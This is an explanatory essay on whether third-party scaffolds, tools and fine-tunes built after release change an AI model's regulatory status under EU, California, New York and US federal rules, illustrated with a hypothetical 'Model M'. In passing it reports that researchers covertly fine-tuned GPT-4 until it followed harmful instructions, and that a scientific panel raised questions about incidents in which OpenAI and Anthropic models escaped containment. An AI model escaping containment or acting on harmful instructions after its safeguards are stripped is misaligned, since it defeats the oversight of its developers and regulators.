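# Whether third-party scaffolds and tools built after release change an AI model's regulatory status

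## Regulatory status and what outsiders add after release

Some laws place extra duties on companies that develop the most capable AI models. A model is the trained core of a product such as a chatbot. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts and which determine how inputs become outputs. A model's regulatory status, or designation, is whether it belongs to the class that carries the extra duties. Companies and regulators usually settle that status around the time of training or release. Afterwards, other firms, researchers and hobbyists write software around the model, connect it to tools and train it further, and some of this work raises its capabilities well above what its developer measured. People disagree about whether the developer's legal position should then change.

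### Why some laws single out certain models

The European Union's AI Act has two tiers for general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other firms can build into many products. In the lower tier, a model's provider (whoever develops it and puts it on the market under their own name) must document the model and respect copyright. The upper tier covers general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk" (systemic-risk models). According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, their providers must also evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses; assess and reduce risks at the level of the whole Union; report serious incidents; and secure the model and its physical infrastructure. According to *Recital 111* in the Act's preamble, systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities", so the upper tier should contain the models that match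 or exceed the most advanced ones.

Similarly, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) aims to alert the public to serious harms from the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Developers of what the law calls frontier models must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The legislators conceded that models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks too, and that this might require another law.

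Both laws reserve heavy safety duties for the few developers whose models could do the most damage, because those duties cost money and staff. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which informed the state's law, compares this with American banking rules, under which the Federal Reserve supervises banks with $250 billion or more in assets more closely. A threshold of this kind applies extra duties to whoever exceeds a fixed value of some quantity. For AI models, the difficulty is choosing which quantity to use.

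### Training compute and measured capability

Most lawmakers so far have based their thresholds on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The EU presumes that a model belongs in the upper tier above 10^25 FLOP, and California's threshold is 10^26. An advantage of compute is that developers have to budget for a training run before starting it, so they can tell in advance whether it will cross a threshold. The EU relies on this by requiring providers to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting its threshold or learning that they will.

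Regulators could instead test the finished model and compare its score with a threshold. The EU's rule combines the two approaches. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model belongs in the class if it has "high impact capabilities", and the compute figure only creates a presumption that it does. The Commission can also designate a model below the figure, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. The capability standard rises over time because it is set relative to the most advanced models.

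*The California Report* describes the drawbacks of each choice. A model's test results are available only once the model exists, which is too late for some duties. A regulator cannot sensibly require a developer to have followed certain practices with its training data if the developer learns only after release that it is covered. Capability is easier for outsiders to check because they can rerun a test, whereas checking a compute figure may require monitoring the developer's machines. Outside checking matters because a rule can fail when companies decide for themselves whether it covers them. The report notes that this happened with an earlier AI policy in New York, where companies widely concluded that they had nothing to comply with.

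Compute is also only a stand-in for capability, and it is becoming a less reliable one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, attributes this to two things that now matter more relative to the initial training run: later training by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and the computation used while the model is answering. The reinforcement learning takes place before release, but whoever runs the model controls the computation used for answering. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compared the EU's threshold with a revoked US executive order and the UK's emerging code, and found that none of them attached any duty to computation at the point of use.

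Capability scores have a weakness too, because they depend on how the test is run. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show the most it can do. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the AI Security Institute, a British government body, describes the institute's usual techniques. Testers write prompts that encourage the model to plan or to break a task into parts. They give it a command line, a Python interpreter or internet access. They collect several answers and pick the best, or have several copies of the model criticise one another. The gains can be as large as those from a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, so a tester who skips these steps may badly underestimate the model.

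A score of 31% on a test therefore measures a model together with a particular set of prompts, tools and attempts. According to Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, developers increasingly ask what an actor with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, rather than what the model can do in the abstract. A law that sets a capability threshold would have to make the same choice. If the law names a test and a score but leaves out the tools and the budget, two honest testers can put the same model on opposite sides of the threshold.

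### Scaffolds, tools and fine-tunes

After a model is released, anyone can use the techniques that testers use before release. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) defines a downstream developer as anyone who modifies a model that someone else developed; the organisation that trained and released the model is the upstream developer. The sharing site Hugging Face hosted over 900,000 models by early 2025, many of them apparently modified versions of others, and the number of organisations using Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which permits modification, rose from about 1,000 to 18,000 during 2023. The legal question arises from the minority of downstream products that meaningfully advance the frontier. Goemans and colleagues point out that most products built on leading models do not, so most of what downstream developers build has no bearing on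 regulatory status.

A third-party addition is anything that someone other than the developer builds for a model after its release, such as a scaffold, a tool or a fine-tune.

A scaffold, also called an agent framework, is software around the model. A typical scaffold gives the model a goal and asks for the next step, carries out that step, feeds the result back, and repeats until the task is done. It may store notes so that the model does not lose track, or divide the work among several copies of the model. It doesn't change the model's weights, so a user can swap one scaffold for another. The cost is mostly skilled engineering, plus the computation to run the model repeatedly while building the scaffold and then on every task. This is cheap compared with training a model, and Goemans and colleagues cite cases where teams with few resources managed it. They add that once a method for building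 a scaffold is known, it spreads freely, unlike a model whose developer keeps the weights secret.

Tools are outside programs that a model can call on, such as a web browser, a code interpreter or a database, and they change what the model can reach. A plugin is a tool packaged for other people to install. With a browser, a model can look up a software flaw that was published after its training ended. With a debugger, it can check whether its guess about a flaw is right. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep joined a language model to a code browser and a debugger, and became the first agent of its kind to find a previously unknown vulnerability. Connecting a tool is often easy because the tool already exists. The exceptions are tools that few people have, such as classified data or a government's private network for practising cyberattacks. A developer cannot test its model with those, so it cannot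 easily say what they would add. The EU's AI Act lists "the tools it has access to" among the criteria that the European Commission may weigh when it decides whether to designate a model.

Fine-tuning changes the weights themselves. The downstream developer continues the training, usually on a much smaller set of examples from one field, and produces a new version of the model that it can sell or share separately without changing the original. This takes suitable data and some computing power, but Williams and colleagues report that it typically costs less than 1% of what the original training did. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards, sometimes by accident, because even harmless data can weaken its training to refuse dangerous requests.

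Scaffolds, tools and fine-tuning overlap in practice. A scaffold is of little use without tools, and teaching a model to use an unfamiliar tool can take some fine-tuning. The distinction still matters legally, because a rule based on weights or training compute can cover a fine-tune but will not cover a scaffold or a tool.

How much a developer can see or prevent depends on how it released the model. A hosted model runs on servers the developer controls. Outsiders send it requests and can fine-tune it, if at all, only through the developer's service. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, where the developer has little oversight of what they change. Hosting does not guarantee control, though. Williams and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers covertly fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's own service until it acted on harmful instructions.

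### Entering the class and owing a new assessment

Arguments about third-party additions often treat two questions as one: whether the additions bring a model into the regulated class, and whether the developer of a model already in that class must assess it again.

In the EU, a model can enter the regulated category through the automatic presumption or through designation by the Commission, while California's definition of a frontier model depends on compute alone. Separate rules govern new assessments. California requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model "or a substantially modified version" of an existing one, and a large developer must include summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk. Each large developer sets its own test for a substantial modification and explains it in its published plan. The duty arises only when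 the developer deploys something, so an outsider who releases a powerful framework does not trigger it. In the EU, providers must keep a model's documentation up to date throughout its life. The code of practice, which the Commission accepts as one way of complying, includes post-market monitoring, the continued gathering of information about a model once it is on the market.

When an outside scaffold doubles a model's score on some dangerous task, the regulatory question depends on how much compute the developer used in training. If it used 3×10^25 FLOP, the model was in the EU's upper tier from the start, so the scaffold does not change its status. The scaffold may well have made the existing risk assessment out of date, though, and the remedy is to redo the assessment. If the developer used a fifth as much, it has no such assessment to redo. The only question is whether it should now take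 on all the upper-tier duties for a model that it has already released and may no longer control.

### Model M

A hypothetical model, M, illustrates the disagreements. Its developer trained it with 6×10^24 FLOP, 60% of the EU's compute threshold, and offers it both hosted and as a download. M is also subject to a hypothetical capability rule with a threshold of 50% on a test of hacking skill. With its developer's own scaffold, M scores 31%. Six months after release, an outside group publishes a new agent framework that raises M's score to 58%, and another firm uses 3×10^22 FLOP on a fine-tune that raises it to 54%.

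| Version of M | Total training compute (FLOP) | Score on the hacking test | Position under the 50% rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| At release, with its developer's scaffold | 6×10^24 | 31% | Below the line |
| With the outside framework | 6×10^24 | 58% | Above the line |
| After the other firm's fine-tune | 6.03×10^24 | 54% | Above the line |

Outsiders have barely changed M's position under a compute rule. The framework added no training, and the fine-tune added half of one per cent to M's training compute. It would take more than 130 successive fine-tunes of that size to bring M up to 10^25 FLOP. Under the capability rule, M has crossed the threshold twice, though in different senses. The framework works with every copy of M and runs the weights the developer released, so it is debatable whether M gained an ability or already had one that nobody had drawn out. The fine-tune is a separate set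 of weights, and the original M is no better at hacking than before. The developer can refuse the framework's requests to the hosted version, but it can do nothing about the copies that people have already downloaded.

There are four main positions on what should follow. Under the first, M's status depends only on its developer's own training, so M remains outside the class whatever other people build. Under the second, status depends on what the model can now do, so M enters the class and its developer takes on the duties. Under the third, the status passes to whoever added the capability, here the makers of the framework or the firm that did the fine-tuning. Under the fourth, lawmakers should attach the duties to something other than models, such as companies, cloud providers or AI agents.

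## The view that status is fixed by what the developer trained

On this view, a model's regulatory status depends only on the training its developer carried out, so nothing an outsider builds afterwards can bring the model into the regulated class. The view concerns only entry to the class, not the duty to reassess a model already in it.

### The case for a fixed status

Defenders of this view base it on what the developer controls. A developer decides how much computation to use, which data to train on and whether to release the weights, but not what a stranger builds six months later, which it may never hear of. The law sometimes holds one party responsible for what another does, but within limits. Under the first version of New York's RAISE Act, the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), harm that someone else inflicted would have counted as the developer's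 only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the other person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable, and a different design or better safeguards could have prevented it. A defender of fixed status can accept a test like that for a particular disaster and still object to making a company's standing duties depend on a stranger's work.

A company also needs to know its regulatory status by release day, because several of the duties fall due at or before release, and it can estimate training compute by then. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include a formula for a common kind of language model. Compute is roughly 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters (the weights) and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, used in training. If Model M has 100 billion parameters and was trained on 10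 trillion tokens, the formula gives 6×10^24 FLOP. The developer can do this calculation before it buys any computing time, but it has no comparable way to calculate what outsiders will build. The Commission accepts estimates that the provider judges accurate to within 30%, which leaves some doubt close to the 10^25 threshold. For example, a developer that reports 8×10^24 FLOP may have used slightly more than 10^25.

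California has written this preference into law, in a statute reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025). Every year the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition of a frontier model, and its first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027. It must consider how early a developer can work out its own status, how simple the definition is to apply, and whether outsiders can check the answer.

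A model's status would be hard to settle if outsiders could change it. If the outside framework could bring M into the class, a regulator would have to decide whether one published result is enough, how much money testers may spend, and whether M leaves the class again if the group withdraws its framework. Many scaffolds work with more than one model, so a single release could push several developers' models over the threshold at once, and a competitor could build one for that purpose. In the EU, a provider's duties generally begin when its model meets the condition for the class, so a developer could be in breach before it had heard of the scaffold. A regulator could reduce this problem by starting the duties only when the developer receives notice, as the Commission does when it designates a model by decision.

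The burden would fall most heavily on developers that publish their weights, because outsiders can do the most with a model they can download. In the EU, a provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence and does not make money from it need not keep technical documentation for regulators, supply documentation to firms that build on the model, or appoint an EU representative if it is based elsewhere. It loses these exemptions if the model enters the systemic-risk class. If outsiders' work could move a model into that class, keeping the weights private would be the safest way to prevent this.

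Critics can answer that the developer itself published the weights, with known consequences. SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to others "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", and a company that invites modification cannot easily claim to be surprised by it. This is a good reason to make developers plan for outside additions before release, but a weaker one for changing a developer's status afterwards, when it can no longer undo publication.

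### Compute definitions in California and New York

California's law comes close to the pure form of this view. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model (similar to the EU's general-purpose model) trained using more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that "the developer applies". An outsider's fine-tune therefore doesn't count toward the original developer's total. A scaffold adds nothing to the count, whoever builds it.

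The developer's own later training does count, so a model's status can still change after release. A developer that trained a model with 9×10^25 operations and used another 2×10^25 for reinforcement learning a year later would cross the threshold, but by its own choice.

The wording is less clear about a company that continues training someone else's model. The count includes the original run of a "preceding foundation model", which suggests that the second company inherits the earlier compute. But a frontier developer is a person who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power, which suggests that the second company must have used all of it itself. A firm that adds 2×10^25 operations to another company's 9×10^25 could argue that it has produced a frontier model but is not a frontier developer.

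California requires a transparency report for a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, with details such as its intended uses and restrictions. This requirement applies only to models that are already frontier models, so it cannot make another model one. California asks for very little on models outside that class. It encourages frontier developers to report critical safety incidents involving their other models, but does not require it. If a criminal used M and the outside framework to cause a billion dollars of damage, SB 53 would not require M's developer to report anything.

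New York now uses the same definition almost word for word. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* replaced the 2025 text of the RAISE Act. The governor signed it in March 2026, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers. The makers of M's new framework would therefore not be frontier developers under this law either.

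The replacement dropped two provisions of the 2025 text that took more account of later work. The first covered some models made by knowledge distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. It applied if the larger model was a frontier model and the computation for the smaller one cost more than $5 million. The second required large developers to describe how they would test whether someone could modify the model, run it with more computation or combine it with other software in a way that raised the risk of critical harm. This testing duty was compatible with a fixed status because it applied only to models already in the class and made their developers think about scaffolds before release.

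The governor's office had also considered modifications by outsiders. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the memo that accompanied the governor's signature in December 2025. The memo describes an agreement under which a developer reporting an incident with a model modified by "an unaffiliated third party" could state the limits of its own knowledge. S. 8828 contains no such language, although it preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

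### The EU presumption and the lifecycle rule

The EU's threshold is a tenth of California's and carries less legal weight. The provider of a model above it may try to show that the model falls short of the most advanced ones, and the Commission can designate models below it, which a purely fixed rule would not allow. But the Commission's definition of a single model brings the presumption for models above the threshold close to the fixed view.

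Developers keep training, compressing and merging weights, so it is hard to say where one model stops and the next begins. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins at the start of the large pre-training run that builds its general abilities. Any later development by the provider or on its behalf, before or after release, belongs to the same model. A provider therefore cannot reset its compute total by calling each update a new model. If it estimates a total below 10^25 FLOP, it must keep tracking the total throughout the lifecycle and notify the Commission if the model is going to cross that threshold.

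Different rules apply when another actor modifies the model, and a modifier that uses enough compute becomes the provider of the modified model. If M's developer used another 5×10^24 FLOP on M a year after release, the total would reach 1.1×10^25 and the presumption would apply. If fifty unrelated firms together used that much on separate fine-tunes, M's own total would stay at 6×10^24.

Fine-tuning through a hosted service is a harder case because the customer chooses the data but the weights stay on the developer's servers. The Commission says regulators must decide case by case who has modified the model, and that control over the weights may be an important factor. Some of the computation that customers pay for could therefore count as the developer's.

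### The federal definition of 2026

In the US, President Trump's Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), relies on a model's cyber capabilities rather than its training compute. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, by the law firm Taft, describes a classified benchmarking process that measures these capabilities, which officials use to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model meets the threshold, according to Pillsbury, another law firm. Developers take part voluntarily, and the order rules out reading it as a licensing scheme.

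Few people outside the government and the participating companies can tell which models this definition covers. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported in August that the administration did not plan to publish its arrangement with the leading companies, including the thresholds and the models covered. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to release it. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, describes covered models as those that match or exceed the capabilities of today's most advanced ones, so the threshold would change as models improve. This is much less useful than a fixed FLOP threshold to a small company deciding whether to publish a model.

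The federal scheme does resemble the fixed view in that officials decide a model's status before release. Pillsbury describes a process for models still under development, in which the government gets access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners do. A scaffold that an outsider publishes six months after release comes too late to affect that decision. Officials can account for part of the gain from later scaffolds only by testing the model with strong scaffolds of their own.

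### Gains that involve no training

The main objection to a compute threshold is that it does not count improvements made without training. The outside framework raised M's score by 27 points without changing its training compute. The rule therefore treats two models with the same compute alike, though they may pose very different risks. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) quotes the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who writes that many improvements are "completely ignored by compute thresholds". It also cites the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who argues that a threshold gives providers a reason to optimise their models to stay under it.

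One reply is that a threshold only has to pick out developers who deserve closer attention, and that legislators can lower it if better tools make smaller models dangerous. Such a change follows a public process and applies equally to all developers, but it is slow. SB 53 provides for annual recommendations, which take effect only if the legislature enacts them, whereas a good scaffold can spread within days.

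Another reply, from Pistillo and Villalobos, is to adjust the threshold. They wrote while the Biden administration's Executive Order 14110, which set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, was still in force. They examined four techniques that let a developer gain capability with less training compute, and proposed an adjustment for each.

Fine-tuning usually takes little compute, and counting all of it would cover tens of thousands of small modified models. Pistillo and Villalobos therefore looked for the smallest amount of extra training that reliably makes a model more capable in general. They measured capability by test loss, a model's error in predicting text outside its training data. The standard deviation of the loss is about 1%, so they require an improvement of about 2% to count it as real. Under a published scaling law, loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15,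 so a 2% improvement takes 0.98^(−1/0.15), or about 1.144, times the original compute. They round the extra 14.4% up to 15% and would count fine-tuning towards the threshold only if it uses more than that share of the original compute.

This floor works better for general ability than for particular dangerous skills. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves chart three families of fine-tuned models, all with fine-tuning compute below 10% of training compute, and note that fine-tuning can significantly affect narrow tasks. They also cite a method that drastically improved performance on some tasks for between 0.1% and 1% of the original cost. The firm that fine-tuned M used half of one per cent and gained 23 points on the hacking test.

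Model reuse means building on what an earlier model has learned. Besides distillation, it includes kickstarting, in which a student learns from a trained agent's demonstrations and may surpass it, and reincarnation, which uses earlier agents to speed up reinforcement learning. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reuse cuts compute by up to tenfold. They suggest either covering every model whose teacher is above the threshold or dividing the threshold by ten for reused models, which would make it 10^24 FLOP in the EU. Tenfold is high for distillation. In one experiment they chart, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold reduction.

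In model expansion, a developer adds untrained parameters to a trained model and then trains the larger model. Pistillo and Villalobos found compute savings of 20% to 76% in published experiments. They would lower the EU threshold for expanded models to 5×10^24 FLOP, or to 2×10^24 to be cautious.

Their last adjustment concerns inference, the computation a model uses to answer a request. Using 100 to 1,000 times the usual amount on each request can improve capability about as much as a hundredfold increase in training compute. Capability then tends to level off, except in mathematics and coding, where the gains continue for longer. Pistillo and Villalobos would treat a model as over the threshold if the extra inference is equivalent to enough additional training compute to cross it. They acknowledge that this would be difficult to enforce, because hundreds of smaller models could qualify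 if people ran them intensively enough.

Lawmakers have adopted little of this. California and New York count the compute a developer uses for its own fine-tuning, with no 15% minimum. New York dropped its distillation clause when it replaced its law in 2026. Under the Commission's guidelines, providers that distill a model need not count the compute used to train the parent model, but they must count the compute they use to generate private synthetic training data.

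The adjustments for fine-tuning, reuse and expansion fit the fixed view well, because they depend on what the developer did and the developer can calculate them by release day. They prevent some ways of evading the rule but do not cover an outsider's scaffold, and Pistillo and Villalobos list scaffolding among the techniques that need further research. The inference adjustment comes closest to covering one, since many scaffolds work by running the model repeatedly.

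### Model M under a fixed rule

M is outside the class under every compute rule now in law, and the outsiders' work does not change that. The proposed adjustments would change M's status only if its developer had made it in a particular way, or if status depended on how people run it.

| Rule | Threshold | M's position |
|---|---|---|
| EU presumption | 10^25 FLOP | Outside, at 6×10^24 |
| California and New York definitions | 10^26 FLOP | Outside |
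| Adjustment for fine-tuning | 10^25 FLOP, counting fine-tuning above 15% of original compute | Outside; the other firm's fine-tune used 0.5% |
| Adjustment for reuse | 10^24 FLOP, if the developer distilled M from another model | Inside from release |
| Adjustment for expansion | 5×10^24 FLOP, if the developer expanded a smaller model | Inside from release |
| Adjustment for inference | 10^25 FLOP, including the training equivalent of extra inference | Depends on how each user runs M |

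The inference adjustment would undo the advantages of a fixed status. M would reach 10^25 FLOP at about 1.7 times its training compute. At the exchange rate that Pistillo and Villalobos use, if it holds for small increases, about twice the usual computation per request would be enough. A scaffold that asks M for three answers and keeps the best one would exceed that. M would then be in the class for some users and not others, and its developer could not have known on release day which users would do this. For the hosted version, the developer could cap the computation per request and count the capped amount toward the threshold, so its own decision would again determine M's status. It would have no such cap on downloaded copies.

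A consistent defender of the fixed view would therefore reject the inference adjustment for open-weight models and leave M outside the class. No one would then have to assess M as it now performs. Its developer would owe no systemic-risk assessment, and neither would the group that wrote the framework, because it did no training. The 58% score would have no legal effect unless a regulator could act on capability directly.

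## The view that status follows what the model can now do

On this view, a model's regulatory status depends on its present capability, including what it gains from software that other people have written.

### The case for following capability

If M scores 31% at release and 58% six months later with the outside framework, on the same weights, then M was already capable of 58% at release and the developer's testing missed it. Suppose another company had trained an identical model, N, and written the same framework in-house before release. N would have scored 58% at release and entered the class immediately under a capability rule. If M stays outside the class, the law treats two equally dangerous products differently because of who wrote the framework, and it favours the developer that put less work into testing.

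An attack harms its victims just as much when a third party built the framework it uses. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk, as quoted by the law firm Paul, Weiss, concerns negative effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society that "can be propagated at scale across the value chain". The value chain includes firms that build on a model, so the definition covers harm caused through their products.

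Test results also go out of date. EU legislators anticipated this in recital 111 of the AI Act, where they wrote that a model's full capabilities might be better understood after its release, or once deployers (the organisations that use it) interact with it. A rule based only on what the developer knew on release day leaves out the period in which most of the evidence appears.

The claim that M already had the ability is the most debatable part of this case. A framework may contain an expert's step-by-step attack plan, or a tool that finds software flaws without much help from any model. One way to check is to run the same framework with other models. If a much weaker model also scores about 50%, most of the ability comes from the framework and M's 58% is poor evidence of what M can do, but if the weaker model stays near 5%, most of the ability comes from M. The claim is weaker still for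 fine-tuning, because the 54% score comes from new weights that the original developer never released.

### Routes into the EU class after release

The EU's rules do not limit entry into the systemic-risk class to release day. Under Article 51(1)(a), a model belongs in the class if an evaluation using "appropriate technical tools and methodologies" shows that it has high-impact capabilities. The clause does not specify when the evaluation takes place or who carries it out. If a good outside framework is an appropriate tool for evaluating M, M could meet the condition six months after release, even though its training compute is below the level at which the presumption applies. Recital 111 limits the compute count to work done "prior to deployment", but it places no such limit on capabilities.

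In practice the European Commission treats this clause as a compute rule. In its FAQ, it calls the clause the "compute threshold condition" and describes notification only for models that reach the compute figure. The Commission must amend the thresholds and add benchmarks when necessary to keep up with technology, but its consolidated text of Article 51, as of 27 July 2026, still contains a compute figure and no benchmark. A developer below that figure therefore has no official test to measure its model against. This may change. In its guidelines, the Commission undertakes to keep looking for other criteria that small companies could apply easily, though that passage concerns the lower tier.

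Designation under Article 51(1)(b) fits the capability view better, because the Commission can designate a model regardless of its training compute. The Commission can start the process itself or act on a "qualified alert" from its scientific panel of independent experts. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, it may also designate a model that presents systemic risks if the provider failed to give the required notification.

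For M, the process might begin when the outside group publishes its 58% result. The panel could alert the Commission, or the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, could learn of the result another way. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for downstream providers. The Commission can then demand information from M's developer and evaluate the model itself. If it concludes that M's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, it can adopt a decision that places the duties on M's developer.

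The Commission must weigh the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act (full text at artificialintelligenceact.eu). Third parties can influence only some of these criteria after release.

| Annex XIII criterion | Can outsiders change it for a released model? |
|---|---|
| (a) Number of parameters | No, except by making a separate version |
| (b) Quality or size of the data set | No, except by making a separate version |
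| (c) Training compute | No, except by making a separate version |
| (d) Types of input and output | Partly, since a tool can turn a model's text into images or actions |
| (e) Benchmarks and evaluations, including autonomy, scalability and tools | Yes |
| (f) Reach, presumed high at 10,000 registered business users in the EU | Yes, if a popular framework attracts customers |
| (g) Number of registered end-users | Yes, in the same way |

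Under criteria (f) and (g), an addition could contribute to a designation without making the model more capable. A framework that made M convenient for accountants might bring M's hosted version past 10,000 business customers. The Commission would still have to judge the model on all the criteria together.

### Whose tools count

Criterion (e) includes "the tools it has access to". For a hosted model with a built-in browser and code interpreter, this covers at least the tools its developer supplies. It is unclear from the wording whether the criterion also covers tools that someone else connects later.

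A developer in M's position would argue for the narrow reading. The Act regulates models and AI systems separately, and a scaffold belongs to the system that a downstream firm builds around the model. The European Commission explained in its March 2025 Q&A, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, that the duties for general-purpose models concern the model, whatever its eventual use. If third-party tools counted, a developer's status would depend on the most powerful tool anyone had attached to its model.

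The best evidence for the broad reading is in the same document, where the Commission says that some models below the threshold may also pose systemic risks, "for example through reach, scalability, or scaffolding". Scaffolding is mostly the work of people who build on a model, so the Commission apparently had their additions in mind. The narrow reading also works badly for open-weight models. Downloaded weights come without a browser, debugger or command line, so on a strict reading such a model would have access to no tools, even if thousands of people were running it as a hacking agent.

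The Commission's more recent answers are less explicit. On AI agents, the Commission says a model's level of autonomy or "tool use" can be "decisive" in a designation, but calls its thinking on agents preliminary. "Tool use" could mean a model's trained ability to operate tools, which developers can test before release, or the tools people have actually given it. The general FAQ explains designation without mentioning scaffolding. None of these documents is legally binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

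A reading between these two would count tools that an ordinary deployer could obtain and connect at modest cost, but not rare ones such as a government's private network. It would count the outside framework, because anyone can download it. This reading gives criterion (e) some effect for open-weight models without making their status depend on what the best-equipped state could build.

### Leaving the class

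Designation does not lapse when a framework disappears or when other models overtake the designated one. The provider has to request a reassessment, and cannot do so until six months after the designation decision. The request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since that decision. The European Commission must take the request into account but need not reassess the model. If it does reassess the model and keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

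The requirement for new reasons limits what a provider can achieve by requesting reassessment. If M's developer thinks the Commission overestimated M from the start, it has to contest the original decision, because a mistake made then doesn't count as a new reason. It could ask for reassessment if someone discovered after the decision that the framework's result depended on a flaw in the test. For a hosted model, the developer could show that it now blocks the framework's requests. For the downloaded copies, it could argue little except that the most advanced models had since moved well ahead.

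### The record so far

By early December 2026, there was no public sign that the Commission had designated any model under Article 51(1)(b), let alone one that an outside scaffold had improved. A designation should eventually become visible, because Article 52 requires the Commission to publish and update a list of systemic-risk models, subject to trade secrets. In August, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the Dublin research group AIAL, described two OpenAI models as posing systemic risk because of their technical advances, size and leading position. It cited no official list, but this is weak evidence that none existed, since the group was studying summaries of training data.

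The enforcement system is also new. The Commission could enforce the rules for general-purpose models only from 2 August 2026. Mätzler reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models. The scientific panel's members took office in June. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the panel contributed questions to the AI Office about incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had escaped containment. On 23 November the panel was still deciding the scope of its first work on evaluations, cyber risk and other areas. The Commission's account mentions no qualified alert. The lack of designations is therefore no evidence that the Commission has rejected the broad reading of criterion (e), because it has had little time to use the power.

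### A bar that moves with the best models

Article 3(64) of the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI ...". This threshold is relative, so a scaffold that helps every model raises the threshold too.

Suppose the most advanced model scores 72% on the hacking test when M is released with 31%. The gap is 41 points. Now the outside framework appears, M rises by 27 points to 58%, and the leading model rises by 18 to 90%. The gap has narrowed to 32 points and M is still well outside the class. In general, M enters only if its gain exceeds the leader's gain by at least the original gap. If s is a model's score at release and g is its gain from additions, the condition is

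g(M) − g(leader) ≥ s(leader) − s(M).

Here the left side is 9 and the right side is 41. If the line is fixed at 50%, the leader doesn't matter, and M crosses the line once its own gain reaches 19 points.

A scaffold that works equally well with every model can never bring a new one into a class defined only by comparison with other models. An addition that helps only one model is more likely to, so a specialised fine-tune is a better candidate than a general framework. Scaffolds that help some models more than others may or may not change which models are in the class. One that makes up for poor planning may help weak models most, while one that depends on hours of reliable work may help only the strongest.

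Because the comparison is with the highest "recorded" capability, M's status could depend on whether anyone has tested the leader with the new framework. Suppose the leader has been tested only with its developer's own scaffold and has a published score of 55%. M's 58% would then exceed the highest recorded capability. If someone tested the leader with the framework a few weeks later and it scored 80%, M would no longer qualify. The Commission could avoid this by comparing models only under the same scaffold and budget.

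Taken literally, the definition would cover only the best model or a few tied with it. The Commission's 2025 answers use a looser phrase, "one of the most advanced models at that point in time", and the compute presumption keeps older large models in the class unless their providers get an exemption. The comparison with other models therefore matters most for models below the compute threshold, such as M.

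Judging M against the leading model fits poorly with the argument from danger, because the framework helps someone using M to attack a hospital just as much whether the leading model scores 72% or 90%. One answer is that if defenders use the strongest models to find and repair software flaws first, a model scoring 58% may do less damage than it would have a year earlier. The Commission's 2025 answers mention "potential societal adaptation" as a reason the set of regulated models may change. But adaptation depends on defenders acting quickly, and for some dangers, such as help with making a biological weapon, a defence may be slow or impossible to develop.

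Anyone persuaded by the danger argument should prefer a fixed capability threshold to the EU's definition. But with a fixed threshold, each better scaffold would bring more models into the upper tier, including those of small companies far behind the leaders, unless legislators kept raising the threshold. The EU's definition keeps the heavy duties on a few firms, which was one of the reasons for having an upper tier.

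### California's SB 1047

California nearly enacted a law that took outside additions into account in another way. Senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024, and the legislature passed an amended version that August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. The bill's successive versions still show how a legislature can write scaffolds and tools into a statute.

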